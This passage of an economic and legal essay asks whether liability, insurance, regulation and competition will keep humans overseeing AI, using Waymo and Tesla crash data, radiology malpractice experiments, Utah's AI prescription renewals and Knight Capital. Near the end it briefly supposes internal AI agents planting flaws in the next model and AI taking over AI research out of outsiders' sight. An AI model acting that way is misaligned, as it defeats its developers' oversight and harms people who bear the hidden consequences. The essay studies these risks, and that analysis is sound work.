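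Even nominal human oversight may not last once somebody measures how well it works. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans, citing the experiment in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. It still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but for everything else it replaced nominal oversight with an automatic check. An insurer that planted errors to make its claims handlers more careful might see the results and replace their review with an automatic check too.

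## What happens when the machine errs less than the human

Because courts, insurers and customers make mistakes expensive, firms have a reason to keep people while they make fewer mistakes than AI would, and to let them go once AI makes fewer. Premise 4 of the error-cost argument, that oversight will keep saving more than it costs as AI improves, therefore fails in any job where AI comes to make fewer mistakes than the people it would replace.

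People can lose their role in decisions in two steps. First, AI becomes safer than a person working alone, so people stop making the decisions and start checking the AI's. Later, AI alone makes fewer mistakes than AI with a human checker, as it already did with the fake hotel reviews, and people lose the checking role too.

### The crash record

Driving has the best evidence, most of it from Waymo's robotaxis. Waymo (2024) and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with a baseline of more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of human driving. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. The reductions were still 86% and 90% against recent human-driven models with modern safety features, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so Waymo's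 newer cars could explain only a small part of the gap.

The record is now more than ten times as long. In September 2026 Waymo reported on 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through the end of June. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, and 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, made its own count from federal crash reports. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compares about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same places. Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

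The IIHS researchers had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported, and only 64 driverless Waymo crashes qualified. Results also varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. Waymo's safety page reports a 90% reduction for San Francisco, but that figure covers only injury crashes, and Waymo weights its human benchmark toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that IIHS's lower figure for San Francisco may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable.

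Streetsblog USA also objects that the average human driver is far too low a standard, because the average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, whom a taxi company would try not to hire. It says Waymo should compare its cars with sober professionals. Waymo says there are no public data good enough for that comparison. But if professionals had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver, Waymo would still have about 64% fewer than the professionals.

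Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars use only pre-mapped urban roads. Deaths are also too rare to compare, since human drivers would have had about three in 270 million miles at the American average of roughly 1.2 per 100 million. These objections don't seem large enough to reverse the result for injuries in the cities where Waymo operates. The result is much more doubtful for snow and country roads, and for other robotaxi companies, which don't publish their mileage.

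Liability depends partly on the type of crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) explains that a type of crash becomes a smaller share of the total when its rate falls by more than the total rate. Waymo almost eliminated injury crashes at intersections but only halved rear-end injury crashes, so rear-end crashes make up nearly half of its injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. Waymo's cars rarely hit the car in front, so the other driver was probably at fault in most of these rear-end crashes. That may be why Waymo's injury claims fell by more than its injury crashes.

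Judge Hand used his formula to require a barge owner to keep a man aboard, but it could one day count against using a human driver. Waymo's cars have 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.91 for its human benchmark. If each crash costs $100,000, a human driver adds 32 cents of expected harm to every mile. Under Hand's formula, a taxi company that could go driverless for less than 32 cents a mile might be negligent if it didn't.

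### What car insurers charge

In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade began cutting its per-mile price by about half when a customer's Tesla uses Full Self-Driving (Bloomberg, *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use*, 2026). The discount started in Arizona and reached Colorado in June (Recamara, *Lemonade expands Tesla FSD insurance to Colorado*, 2026). In October Lemonade (2026) extended it to Teslas with older hardware. Tesla's own insurance arm also lowers premiums as customers use the system more (Tesla, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for Insurance*).

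Suppose a Lemonade customer pays a base rate plus 6 cents a mile and drives 1,000 miles a month. Letting the car drive 800 of those miles cuts the mileage charge from $60 to $36.

Lemonade charges less when a person supervises the system than when a person drives, and InsideEVs points out that the system still requires that supervision. The discounts therefore don't show that insurers want to remove the human. Lemonade also relies partly on Tesla's own figures, including a claim of seven times fewer major collisions that appears in Lemonade's *Every mile your Tesla drives itself is twice as safe*. Collision figures also depend on the drivers, who probably use the system more on easy roads and who prevent some of its crashes by taking over.

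The discount nevertheless encourages people to supervise the car instead of driving it. IIHS warns that supervising drivers can stop paying attention and that many trust the technology too much. If the driver eventually prevents hardly any crashes, the insurer will have no reason to require a driver.

The insurer of a fully driverless fleet has to decide how far the fleet's record in Phoenix applies to a city with snow. Actuaries often handle this by taking a weighted average of a company's own record and a broader benchmark. Suppose human-driven taxis cost $100 in claims per 1,000 miles and a driverless fleet's record elsewhere suggests $10. An insurer that gives that record 30% weight in a new city would charge $73, and would cut the price as the fleet builds a local record. The financial pressure on human drivers would then grow city by city. Waymo has already partnered with Allianz Partners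 on insurance and claims in Europe, where it plans to start in London and Munich.

### The people behind a driverless car

Waymo still employs people to help its cars. In an unclear situation, a car can send a question to a remote assistant, who sees its camera views. The assistant might confirm that a road is closed, choose a lane or propose a path around an obstacle. The car's software still drives and can reject the proposal. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars.

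Waymo's remote assistants don't watch each car and would usually be too slow to prevent a crash. The system is fully automated with human support, because the software controls when a person gets involved. The assistants mainly keep cars from getting stuck, and they can fail to do so when many cars need help at once. During a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, cars sent so many requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights that responses were slow, some cars blocked the streets, and Waymo had to suspend its service.

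Engineers and managers have more control, because they choose where the cars may drive, approve new software and can take the fleet off the road. A taxi company with 3,000 drivers can replace most of them with self-driving cars and still have humans make those larger decisions.

### Doctors who disagree with the AI

*When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), by the legal scholars Michael Froomkin and Ian Kerr and the computer scientist Joelle Pineau, predicted the same reversal in medicine. Malpractice law requires doctors to meet the standard of competent practice. Once AI is clearly better at a diagnosis, a harmed patient can argue that a competent hospital would have used it. Doctors and AI may at first do best together because they make different mistakes. But as AI improves, overruling it becomes harder for a doctor to defend, and hospitals face pressure to leave the diagnosis to the machine.

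Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau thought this could eventually make medicine worse. If most diagnoses in hospital records came from AI, developers would have fewer independent human judgments to train on, and doctors would find the AI's decisions harder to audit. They proposed changing malpractice law to keep doctors meaningfully involved, which implies that existing liability law wouldn't do so by itself.

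Jurors already seem to treat doctors more harshly for missing something that an AI found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which people acted as jurors in two invented cases where a radiologist missed an abnormality. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI and what the AI had found. AZmed, which sells AI for radiology, reports the figures for the 1,334 participants. In the case of a missed brain bleed, 72.9% held the radiologist liable if the AI had flagged it, compared with 50.0% if the AI had missed it too. For a missed lung cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%.

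Telling participants about the AI's mistakes removed the effect. When they learned that half of its alarms were false, the share who held the radiologist liable for the brain bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%.

The results don't show that doctors already face more liability for refusing to use AI. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports that 56.3% of mock jurors sided with the patient when no AI was used. Based on these figures, if the AI flags more than about 28% of the brain bleeds a radiologist misses, jurors would be more likely, on average, to side with the patient over a missed bleed than if the radiologist hadn't used AI. AI may also reduce the number of misses, so using it could still lower the radiologist's legal risk overall. But once the AI flags a bleed, the easiest way for the radiologist to avoid blame is to agree with it.

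A later experiment by the same team gives more support to human oversight. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand without the AI. A hospital worried about such lawsuits would have a reason to pay for independent readings, but these would use up much of the time that AI saves.

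Participants in both experiments read short written cases and faced no lawyers, so real verdicts could differ a good deal.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah agreed to relax its rules so that a company called Doctronic could test an AI system that renews prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The trial covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the AI can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances.

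The company has doctors review the first 250 renewals in each category of drugs. After that, the AI decides by itself and doctors check a random 10%, according to Fortune (2026). The AI also sends uncertain cases to a doctor. If doctors found no errors in 250 renewals, they could only be 95% confident that the true error rate was below about 1.2%. That may be good enough for a routine blood pressure drug, but less so for one that can be dangerous when combined with others.

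Doctronic has malpractice insurance for its AI, and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the policy holds the AI to the same standard as a doctor. The policy covers an AI with a narrow role, the kind of agent that Xu and colleagues thought insurable. Doctronic told regulators that its AI had matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. The figure doesn't show whether the AI or the doctors were right in the four cases where they disagreed, or how well the AI handles renewals.

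In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the AI should need access to a patient's health records. It compared the benefits with how much information American clinicians normally have when they renew prescriptions, so the standard for the AI was ordinary practice rather than an ideal doctor. The trial was still running in July, when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported alarm among doctors, lawyers and public health experts.

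Utah has also approved a second company, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. In the same article, the health law professor Michelle Mello said that most of the drugs are low-risk and that courts haven't settled who is responsible when the AI makes a mistake. Doctronic still found an insurer and removed doctors from most individual decisions. This suggests that legal rules, more than fear of errors, were keeping doctors involved in simple renewals.

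### Why hospitals still hire radiologists

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. The profession has since grown. Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress magazine in 2025 that American radiology residency programmes were offering a record 1,208 places that year and radiologists earned about $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015.

Error costs are part of the explanation. A missed tumour does serious harm, many AI products look for only a few conditions, and a system that works well on one hospital's scanners may do worse on another's. But there are at least three other explanations, so this is weaker evidence for the error-cost argument than it first appears.

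Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time reading scans and much of the rest talking to patients and colleagues, supervising scans and teaching. If AI halved the reading time, total work would fall by 18%, and a 22% increase in the number of scans would restore it. Faster, cheaper readings may lead doctors to order more scans.

Laws and payment rules also keep radiologists involved. Federal rules require a qualified physician to interpret mammograms. Medicare pays physicians to interpret scans but rarely pays for an AI that interprets them alone. A hospital that replaced its radiologists could therefore lose revenue even if the AI never made a mistake.

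Nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes. The chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues suggests that a hospital could already leave some cases to AI without losing accuracy, so error costs are probably not the main reason that radiologists still read nearly everything. If so, the fact that radiologists have kept their jobs is weak evidence that error costs will protect other workers. Those workers may have no licence or federal rule to protect them, and no other tasks to do when AI takes over their main one.

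### When a better average isn't enough

A machine that is safer on average could still fail in ways that people don't. A faulty software update could affect every car in a fleet, while a drunk driver endangers only one stretch of road. Waymo had 47 fewer serious crashes than its human benchmark over its 220.6 million miles through March 2026, so an update would have to cause about 47 extra ones to cancel that advantage. An update that did far less damage could still end the business, because a regulator can ground a whole fleet, as California did to Waymo's rival Cruise in 2023 after a single crash.

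This is a good reason to keep people who test updates, watch for unusual patterns and can stop the fleet, but not a good reason to put a driver in every car. Waymo could double the number of people in those oversight jobs and still employ far fewer people than a taxi company with a fleet of the same size.

Courts could also award higher damages when a machine causes harm than when a person causes the same harm. Waymo's human benchmark has 5.5 times as many injury crashes per mile as its driverless cars, so the average driverless injury crash would have to cost more than 5.5 times as much as a human one before human drivers had lower injury-crash costs per mile. In the Swiss Re comparison of injury claims, the ratio is 12.5. The punitive damages against Tesla raised its total bill to about 5.7 times the compensation, but most injury cases bring no punitive damages, and human drivers also have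 to be paid wages.

A stricter legal standard wouldn't necessarily put people back in control, either. If a court finds a driverless car defective because a better design would have avoided the crash, the manufacturer's cheapest response is usually to adopt that design. Adding a human driver would help only if the driver prevented more crashes than they caused.

The case for human oversight is stronger where nobody knows whether people or AI make fewer mistakes. An insurer can't offer a discount for greater safety that it can't measure, and a court will find it hard to say that a careful firm would have used the machine. Existing custom, which still favours people, therefore matters more.

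### Where people will lose their place first

The reversal should come first where errors are easy to see and people and AI face similar cases:

| Decision | How errors come to light | Can anyone compare people with AI? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driving a taxi | Crashes, almost at once | Yes, per mile |
| Reading a standard scan | Further tests or later illness | Mostly, after a delay |
| Renewing a prescription | Side effects, often hard to trace | Easier to measure agreement than harm |
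| Settling a car claim | Audits for overpayments, complaints for refusals | Better for overpayments than refusals |
| Rejecting a job applicant | Hardly ever | Not without hiring some rejected applicants |
| Setting company strategy | Years later, mixed with luck | Hardly at all |

On this basis, human drivers are likely to be replaced first, starting with taxi drivers in well-mapped cities. Doctors who read standard scans could follow soon after, but licensing and payment rules may delay that by years. Prescription renewals may be automated earlier, even though their errors are harder to trace, because Utah has already relaxed the rule that kept doctors involved.

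People will probably keep deciding strategy and hiring for longer, but their role is less secure than it looks. If nobody can show whether AI makes better or worse hiring decisions than people do, an employer that wants to save money can automate hiring without much fear of losing a lawsuit over the AI's error rate. Custom can then shift gradually, as Sotala predicted.

Some jobs combine errors that are easy to measure with errors that aren't. The car insurer can audit its payments and may soon be able to prove that its AI agent overpays less often than its handlers do. It knows much less about honest drivers whose claims it wrongly refused, because most of them never complain. Proof about overpayment could reasonably justify removing the handlers from payments, but the insurer might then remove them from refusals too, without comparable evidence.

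## Whether an actor that removes its humans suffers for it

A car insurer that removes its claims handlers without good evidence is taking a risk. According to premise 5 of the error-cost argument, the costs arrive soon enough and with enough certainty to stop a defector. Self-driving cars are a good test of this premise because four well-funded companies tried to remove the driver at roughly the same time, with very different results.

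### Uber, Cruise, Tesla and Waymo

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that commercial success in the self-driving car industry has closely tracked safety, and they think safety caused the success. They describe Waymo as cautious and Cruise as more aggressive. They note that critics often accuse Tesla of testing its cars on its customers, and they call the safety culture at Uber's self-driving unit notoriously lax.

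Uber's case comes closest to testing whether a company suffers for removing people. Uber cut the crew in each test car from two people to one a few months before one of the cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Arizona suspended Uber's testing about a week later. In December 2020 Uber handed its self-driving unit to a rival, Aurora, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. The rest of Uber survived, and it now sells rides in other companies' driverless cars, including Waymo's.

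In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, saying the company had misrepresented how safe its cars were. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

Tesla is harder to fit into the pattern. By July 2026 its robotaxis had carried paying customers for 2.5 million miles, but only 380,000 without a safety monitor in the car, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026). Waymo had driven more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March. Tesla is far behind, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. It also kept a monitor in the car for about 85% of its customers' miles, which suggests that even an aggressive company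 worries about the consequences of a bad crash.

But investors have rewarded Tesla for removing people. Reuters' *Tesla shares jump as Musk confirms driverless robotaxi testing* (2025) reports that the company's shares rose by as much as 4.9% when Elon Musk confirmed in December 2025 that it was testing cars with nobody inside. At a valuation of $1.53 trillion, that is roughly $70 billion, nearly 300 times what the jury awarded over the Autopilot crash. The shares rose another 4.2% in January, according to CBT News, when rides without a monitor began in Austin. Investors were presumably responding more to the technical progress than to the removal of people. Still, by the summer, Barclays analysts were saying that many investors thought Tesla was expanding too slowly.

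Tesla went further in September 2026, when it began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no conventional steering wheel or pedals. The same day, the federal road safety regulator opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified the car (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Cybercabs had eight crashes in their first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Webtekno's Turkish report, *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, adds that the four crashes in driverless service happened at about 5 miles an hour or less, and that the two with reported injuries were in tests with a driver aboard. It's too early to say whether Tesla will suffer for removing the driver.

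Four companies are a small sample, and Waymo also had Alphabet's money and a head start of several years. More importantly, all four wanted to remove the driver. The comparison supports automating carefully rather than carelessly, but it doesn't support keeping human drivers, because Waymo, the most successful of the four, also has the most driverless cars.

### How much was the regulators' doing

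Regulation seems to have mattered more in this industry than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest when they describe its role as small but helpful. They think losing its permit was a big part of why Cruise fell behind Waymo, and a state agency took that permit away. Lawsuits and lost customers would have set Cruise back much more slowly.

California has now also acted against Waymo, the safest of the four. On November 11, 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three cars had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo had already recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June because they might drive into construction zones (Miller, 2026,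 *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over how they responded to closed freeway lanes and police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

Waymo says the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so a court would have had no damages to award and an insurer no claim to pay. The error cost was close to zero, but the state acted because of the harm the incidents could have caused.

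Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* explains that Waymo also stopped freeway rides in every city, although California's order applied only in that state. That is some evidence for the error-cost argument, since a company with a good safety record has a lot to lose from one terrible crash. Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. It has therefore had to bring back some of the humans it had removed, but only on freeways, and only until it can satisfy the regulator that it doesn't need them.

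### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Stock trading is a purer test, because a trading firm bears most of its own losses immediately. On August 1, 2012, a software fault at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent out millions of unintended orders within 45 minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The firm lost more than $460 million, or over $10 million a minute, up from first estimates of $440 million.

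Knight still employed people who could have prevented it. The SEC, which regulates American securities markets, found that before trading opened, a Knight system had sent staff 97 automatic emails that identified an error. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

About three-quarters of Knight's market value disappeared in two days. Investors kept the firm alive with roughly $400 million, and *Knight Capital Agrees to $12 Million Settlement for 2012 Errors* (2015) notes that it merged with Getco the following July. Almost all of the punishment came from the market, since the SEC's later fine of $12 million was less than 3% of the loss. The fine was the first penalty under a rule on risk controls that the SEC had adopted in 2010, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel, so neither the rule nor the prospect of ruin had made Knight careful enough.

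Automated trading continued, and *Just how fast?* (MacKenzie, 2019) reports that by 2019 about half of all trading in many of the world's most important financial markets was automated and high-frequency. Getco was itself a high-speed trading firm. Other firms could reasonably conclude that Knight had been careless with its software and that they should test theirs better, but they had no reason to think people should approve each trade, which would have put them out of business.

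Punishing one defector is therefore different from deterring the practice. Suppose that removing a check earns a firm *g* more each year but adds a yearly chance *q* of ruin, and that the firm has *V* to lose. It gains on average by removing the check if

*g* > *q* × *V*

If the extra speed is worth $5 million a year to a firm worth $200 million, the firm will remove the human check unless it thinks the yearly chance of ruin is above one in 40. A rival's collapse matters only if it raises that estimate, and it may barely raise it if the firm's managers think the rival was unusually careless.

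Another trading firm did remove a check like this, because it caused a delay and the firm had been losing the race for speed. In *Be grateful for drizzle* (MacKenzie, 2014), a former high-frequency trader describes what happened not long afterwards. A colleague typed a plus sign for a minus, or the reverse, and the program began repeatedly doubling its positions. The colleague took 52 seconds to notice and stop it, by which time the firm had lost $3 million. The trader's manager calculated that the firm would have gone bankrupt in another 20 seconds. The automatic check would have caught the program much sooner.

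The firm removed the automatic check even though it would have borne the loss itself, at least up to bankruptcy. This is an anecdote from one source, and it concerns the removal of software, not a person. A human was the one who stopped the program. But manual approval takes far longer than an automatic check, so a firm that couldn't tolerate the software's delay couldn't have tolerated a person's. The story also stayed private, so other firms couldn't learn from it.

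### Two rivals and a million decisions

Suppose two rival firms each use an AI agent to make a million decisions a year. As in the earlier examples, a review costs $5 and catches 60% of errors, and each error costs $2,000. Reviewing every decision costs each firm $5 million a year.

If the agent gets 0.2% of decisions wrong, the reviewers catch 1,200 errors a year and save the firm $2.4 million. Review costs $5 million a year, so the firm gains $2.6 million by dropping it. If the agent gets 1% wrong, the reviewers save $12 million, and the firm loses $7 million a year by dropping them.

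That second result depends on premise 2. If the firm bears only 40% of the harm, review at a 1% error rate saves it $4.8 million, so dropping review gains it $0.2 million. Everyone else bears an extra $7.2 million of harm, which leaves society as a whole $7 million worse off.

So far, neither firm has taken customers from the other. Go back to the 1% error rate, with each firm bearing all the harm it causes, and suppose that customers like fast answers. A firm without review takes $10 million a year in profit from a rival that keeps it. Compared with both keeping review, the firm's yearly profit changes as follows:

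| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm keeps review | no change | −$10 million |
| Firm drops review | +$3 million | −$7 million |

Whatever the rival does, the firm is better off dropping review. If both drop it, each ends up $7 million a year worse off than if both had kept their reviewers. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises even though the firms pay for every error they cause. Error costs deter a firm from dropping review only if they exceed the value of the business it can take from its rivals. In this example, that business would have to be worth less than $7 million.

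The firms might escape the dilemma if they watch each other and each expects the other to retaliate if it removes its reviewers. A firm that removed them might gain for a year but may lose more in the years that follow. This works better with two firms than with 50, and better when customers or auditors can see whether a firm still reviews its agent's decisions. If the threat of retaliation isn't enough, both firms would benefit from a rule that made them keep their reviewers.

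### Disasters bigger than the firm

Now suppose dropping review also creates a one-in-50 chance each year of a $1 billion disaster, and the firm is worth $50 million. Society's expected loss is $20 million a year. The firm can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is $1 million a year.

At the 0.2% error rate, and ignoring the rival, the firm still gains $1.6 million a year by dropping review, while society as a whole loses $17.4 million. The firm would need to be worth more than $130 million before the risk of ruin outweighed the $2.6 million it saves a year. It has about an 82% chance of going ten years without a disaster, in which case it would have saved $26 million and could point to a clean record.

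In a 1986 analysis of the *judgment-proof problem*, the economist Steven Shavell showed that people who can't pay for the harm they might cause take too little care, engage in dangerous activities too readily and have little reason to buy liability insurance, since much of the cover would benefit their victims rather than themselves. A negligence rule can help somewhat, because even a firm with limited assets may find that taking the required care costs less than being held liable.

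The usual remedies are to require firms to hold enough assets, to make them buy insurance, or to regulate their precautions directly. If the firm in the example had to buy insurance for the full $1 billion, an insurer that could see whether the firm reviewed its decisions would charge about $20 million a year more without review, so the firm would keep its reviewers. But the specialist AI policies that Trout and colleagues found pay at most $50 million, a twentieth of the coverage the firm would need.

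### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed another remedy in 2024. Some AI disasters would be so large that no court could make anyone pay for them afterwards, a risk Weil calls uninsurable. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could have turned into such a disaster, Weil suggests that courts should make the developer pay compensation plus punitive damages based on the uninsurable risk it created.

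In the example, $950 million of the damages from a $1 billion disaster could not be collected from the firm. With a one in 50 chance of disaster each year, the expected uncollectable loss is $19 million a year. If the same carelessness also causes an average of one smaller accident a year, punitive damages of $19 million for each smaller accident would make the firm bear roughly the full risk.

If smaller accidents happen only once in five years, the damages would have to be $95 million, more than the firm's $50 million. A court could still take all $50 million, or about $10 million a year. Since the firm saves only $2.6 million by dropping review, it would keep its reviewers. The proposal's main attraction is that the penalty doesn't have to be perfect to deter the firm.

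A court would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Experts disagree enormously about the chance of an AI catastrophe, so two juries could easily reach figures that differ a hundredfold, and a firm can't plan around a penalty that unpredictable. American law also generally reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If the smaller accident did $100,000 of damage, a $19 million penalty would be 190 times that. The punitive damages against Tesla were less than five times the compensation, and three state attorneys general still want them reduced.

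Legislatures could change some of these rules, but they can't guarantee that a smaller accident will come before a catastrophic one. If a system works well for years and then fails catastrophically, courts will have had no earlier case in which to award damages for that risk. Firms would also have a strong reason to hide near misses, as the trading firm could. A developer that feared such damages might build a safer model, and the firms that use it could then dismiss their reviewers.

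### Actors that courts and customers barely reach

The error-cost argument gives a criminal almost no reason to keep humans involved. Suppose a fraudster's AI agent makes calls that cost ten cents each, and one call in 1,000 brings in $500. The average call then brings in 50 cents. The agent is very profitable even though it fails 99.9% of the time, because the fraudster loses only ten cents on a failed call and the victims bear any other costs. Paying a person to check each call would cost the fraudster far more than it could bring in.

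Governments are a less extreme case. Voters can punish a ministry for a scandal, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect most accidents to harm the country whose lax rules allowed them. They accept that leaders in a great-power conflict might tolerate accidents at home to help their country's AI industry win. In 2025 they saw no sign of this, because the United States and China were competing more to develop models than to use them quickly.

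Their analysis leaves out military AI, where the incentives are different. An army suffers from some of its own errors, since a drone that attacks its own side's tanks helps the enemy. But civilians harmed in another country can seldom sue, and American law bars claims against the government over combat in wartime. The enemy also takes advantage of delays, often within minutes. An army that expects to lose an engagement because someone has to approve each shot has a reason to remove that person, even if the drone then makes more mistakes.

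The error-cost argument is weak for AI developers that use their own models internally. A developer has good reasons to catch ordinary mistakes, such as broken code or wasted computing, because it bears the losses. But no customer sees the work, and rules such as the EU's new product liability directive apply only to products that reach the market. If an internal agent introduces a flaw into the next model, outsiders may bear the consequences much later without being able to trace them. People who worry about AI taking over AI research think oversight matters most inside these companies, because they expect the takeover to begin there, where a few weeks' lead may be very valuable.

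### Early gains and late penalties

A firm that removes its reviewers saves their wages from the first day. The penalties for failure have taken anything from minutes to years to arrive:

| Failure | Penalty | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knight's software fault, August 2012 | Trading loss of more than $460 million | 45 minutes |
| Uber's fatal crash, March 2018 | Arizona suspends testing | About a week |
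| Cruise's San Francisco crash, October 2023 | California suspends driverless permits | 22 days |
| Knight's software fault, August 2012 | SEC fine of $12 million | 14 months |
| Tesla's fatal Autopilot crash, April 2019 | Verdict of about $243 million, under appeal | More than six years |

Courts were by far the slowest. They were also unreliable, since the Autopilot verdict was the first by a federal jury over a fatal crash involving the system. According to Insurance Journal, earlier lawsuits over Tesla's self-driving features had ended without a trial.

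Delays in paying for harm matter more to some firms than to others. In the earlier example with a 1% error rate, review costs $5 million a year and prevents $12 million of harm. Suppose a firm without reviewers would pay for that harm six years later. A large company that needs a 10% yearly return would value the later bill at about $6.8 million today, so it would keep its reviewers. A start-up whose investors want 30% a year would value it at about $2.5 million and drop its reviewers. This supports Sotala's expectation that start-ups would defect first, even if they could pay the damages when they came due.

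A defector may also escape a penalty by winning before one is imposed. California could bar Waymo from its freeways because passengers have other ways to get to the airport. A government would find it much harder to shut down a company whose agents ran the country's hospitals and banks and half its ministries, however badly those agents behaved.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who share part of this worry, would prevent any one company from gaining so much power. They may well be right, but they are in effect conceding that error costs can't discipline a company once it is large enough.

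### How large the prize might be

The more an actor can gain by removing people, the larger the penalties must be to stop it. RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) gives a rough idea of the possible gain. It simulated an economy with AI tools and an economy with autonomous agents 1,000 times from 2025 to 2045, varying assumptions such as how much computing power an agent needs. The agent economy grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average, and by 2045 it was about 3.6 times as large.

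A few extreme simulations pull that average up. Even at the median growth rates, 4.6% a year with agents and 2.0% with tools, the agent economy would be about 65% larger than the tool economy after 20 years. In about 2% of the simulations, the tool economy came out slightly ahead because the agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

These figures exaggerate what anyone would gain just by removing human oversight. Sytsma assumed that the agents were safe and well aligned and that the transition went smoothly, so the model leaves out the errors that the error-cost argument depends on. It also assumes that the number of humans limits growth in the tool economy, which more or less guarantees the result. And a country where agents did most of the work, but people audited them and could stop them, would still count as an agent economy in the model.

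The agent economy didn't pull ahead immediately, but in most simulations it began to within 10 to 15 years. A cautious country might therefore have some time to see how the agents performed elsewhere before copying them. But the gains were much larger when AI did nearly all of the research than when it did only part, so a country that replaced a few researchers at a time might see little benefit until very late.

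A single firm can gain more from removing human approval as its AI gets faster. Suppose an agent spends nine minutes on a task and a person spends one minute approving it. Removing the person cuts the time from ten minutes to nine. If the agent becomes ten times faster, the task takes 1.9 minutes with the person and 0.9 without, so removing the person more than doubles the speed. If the agent becomes 100 times faster, removing the person makes the task about 12 times faster. An approval step that hardly slowed a firm down in 2025 could later leave it far behind competitors without one, provided that its customers care about the delay. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues found in their survey that many don't.

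### Whether the defector fails first

Defenders of the error-cost argument can reply that a defector has to survive long enough to win. Knight nearly destroyed itself in one morning, and Cruise lasted 14 months after its crash. A defector that grows quickly also makes more decisions, each of which could cause a disaster. If the one-in-50 yearly risk of disaster assumes a million decisions a year, a firm that makes ten million faces a yearly risk of about 18% and has only about a 36% chance of lasting five years.

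This deters a firm that is content with its position, but it is a much weaker deterrent for one that stands to gain a great deal. If winning the market would raise a start-up's value from $50 million to $500 million, a 36% chance of success is worth $180 million. Investors who spread their money over many start-ups would gladly take that gamble, and should do so as long as the chance of success is above 10%. Directors can't spread their careers in the same way, which gives some support to the founder who told Sotala that senior managers are terrified of such risks, though founders of start-ups may be less afraid than most.

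Several defectors may also try at once. If ten start-ups each had an independent 36% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one would survive is about 99%. Most of them would suffer for removing their humans, and the practice would still win. The survivor would then look like proof that people weren't needed, although it might only have been lucky. (If all ten used the same model, one fault could destroy them together, so the true figure would be lower.)

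A bad enough failure could turn the public against unsupervised AI as well as the firm responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor note that nuclear power provoked a backlash that hobbled the industry in many countries. A similar backlash against unsupervised AI would come closer to what premise 5 requires than any lawsuit would. But it would come only after the disaster and would probably hurt careful firms too, as nuclear accidents hurt the operators of well-run plants.

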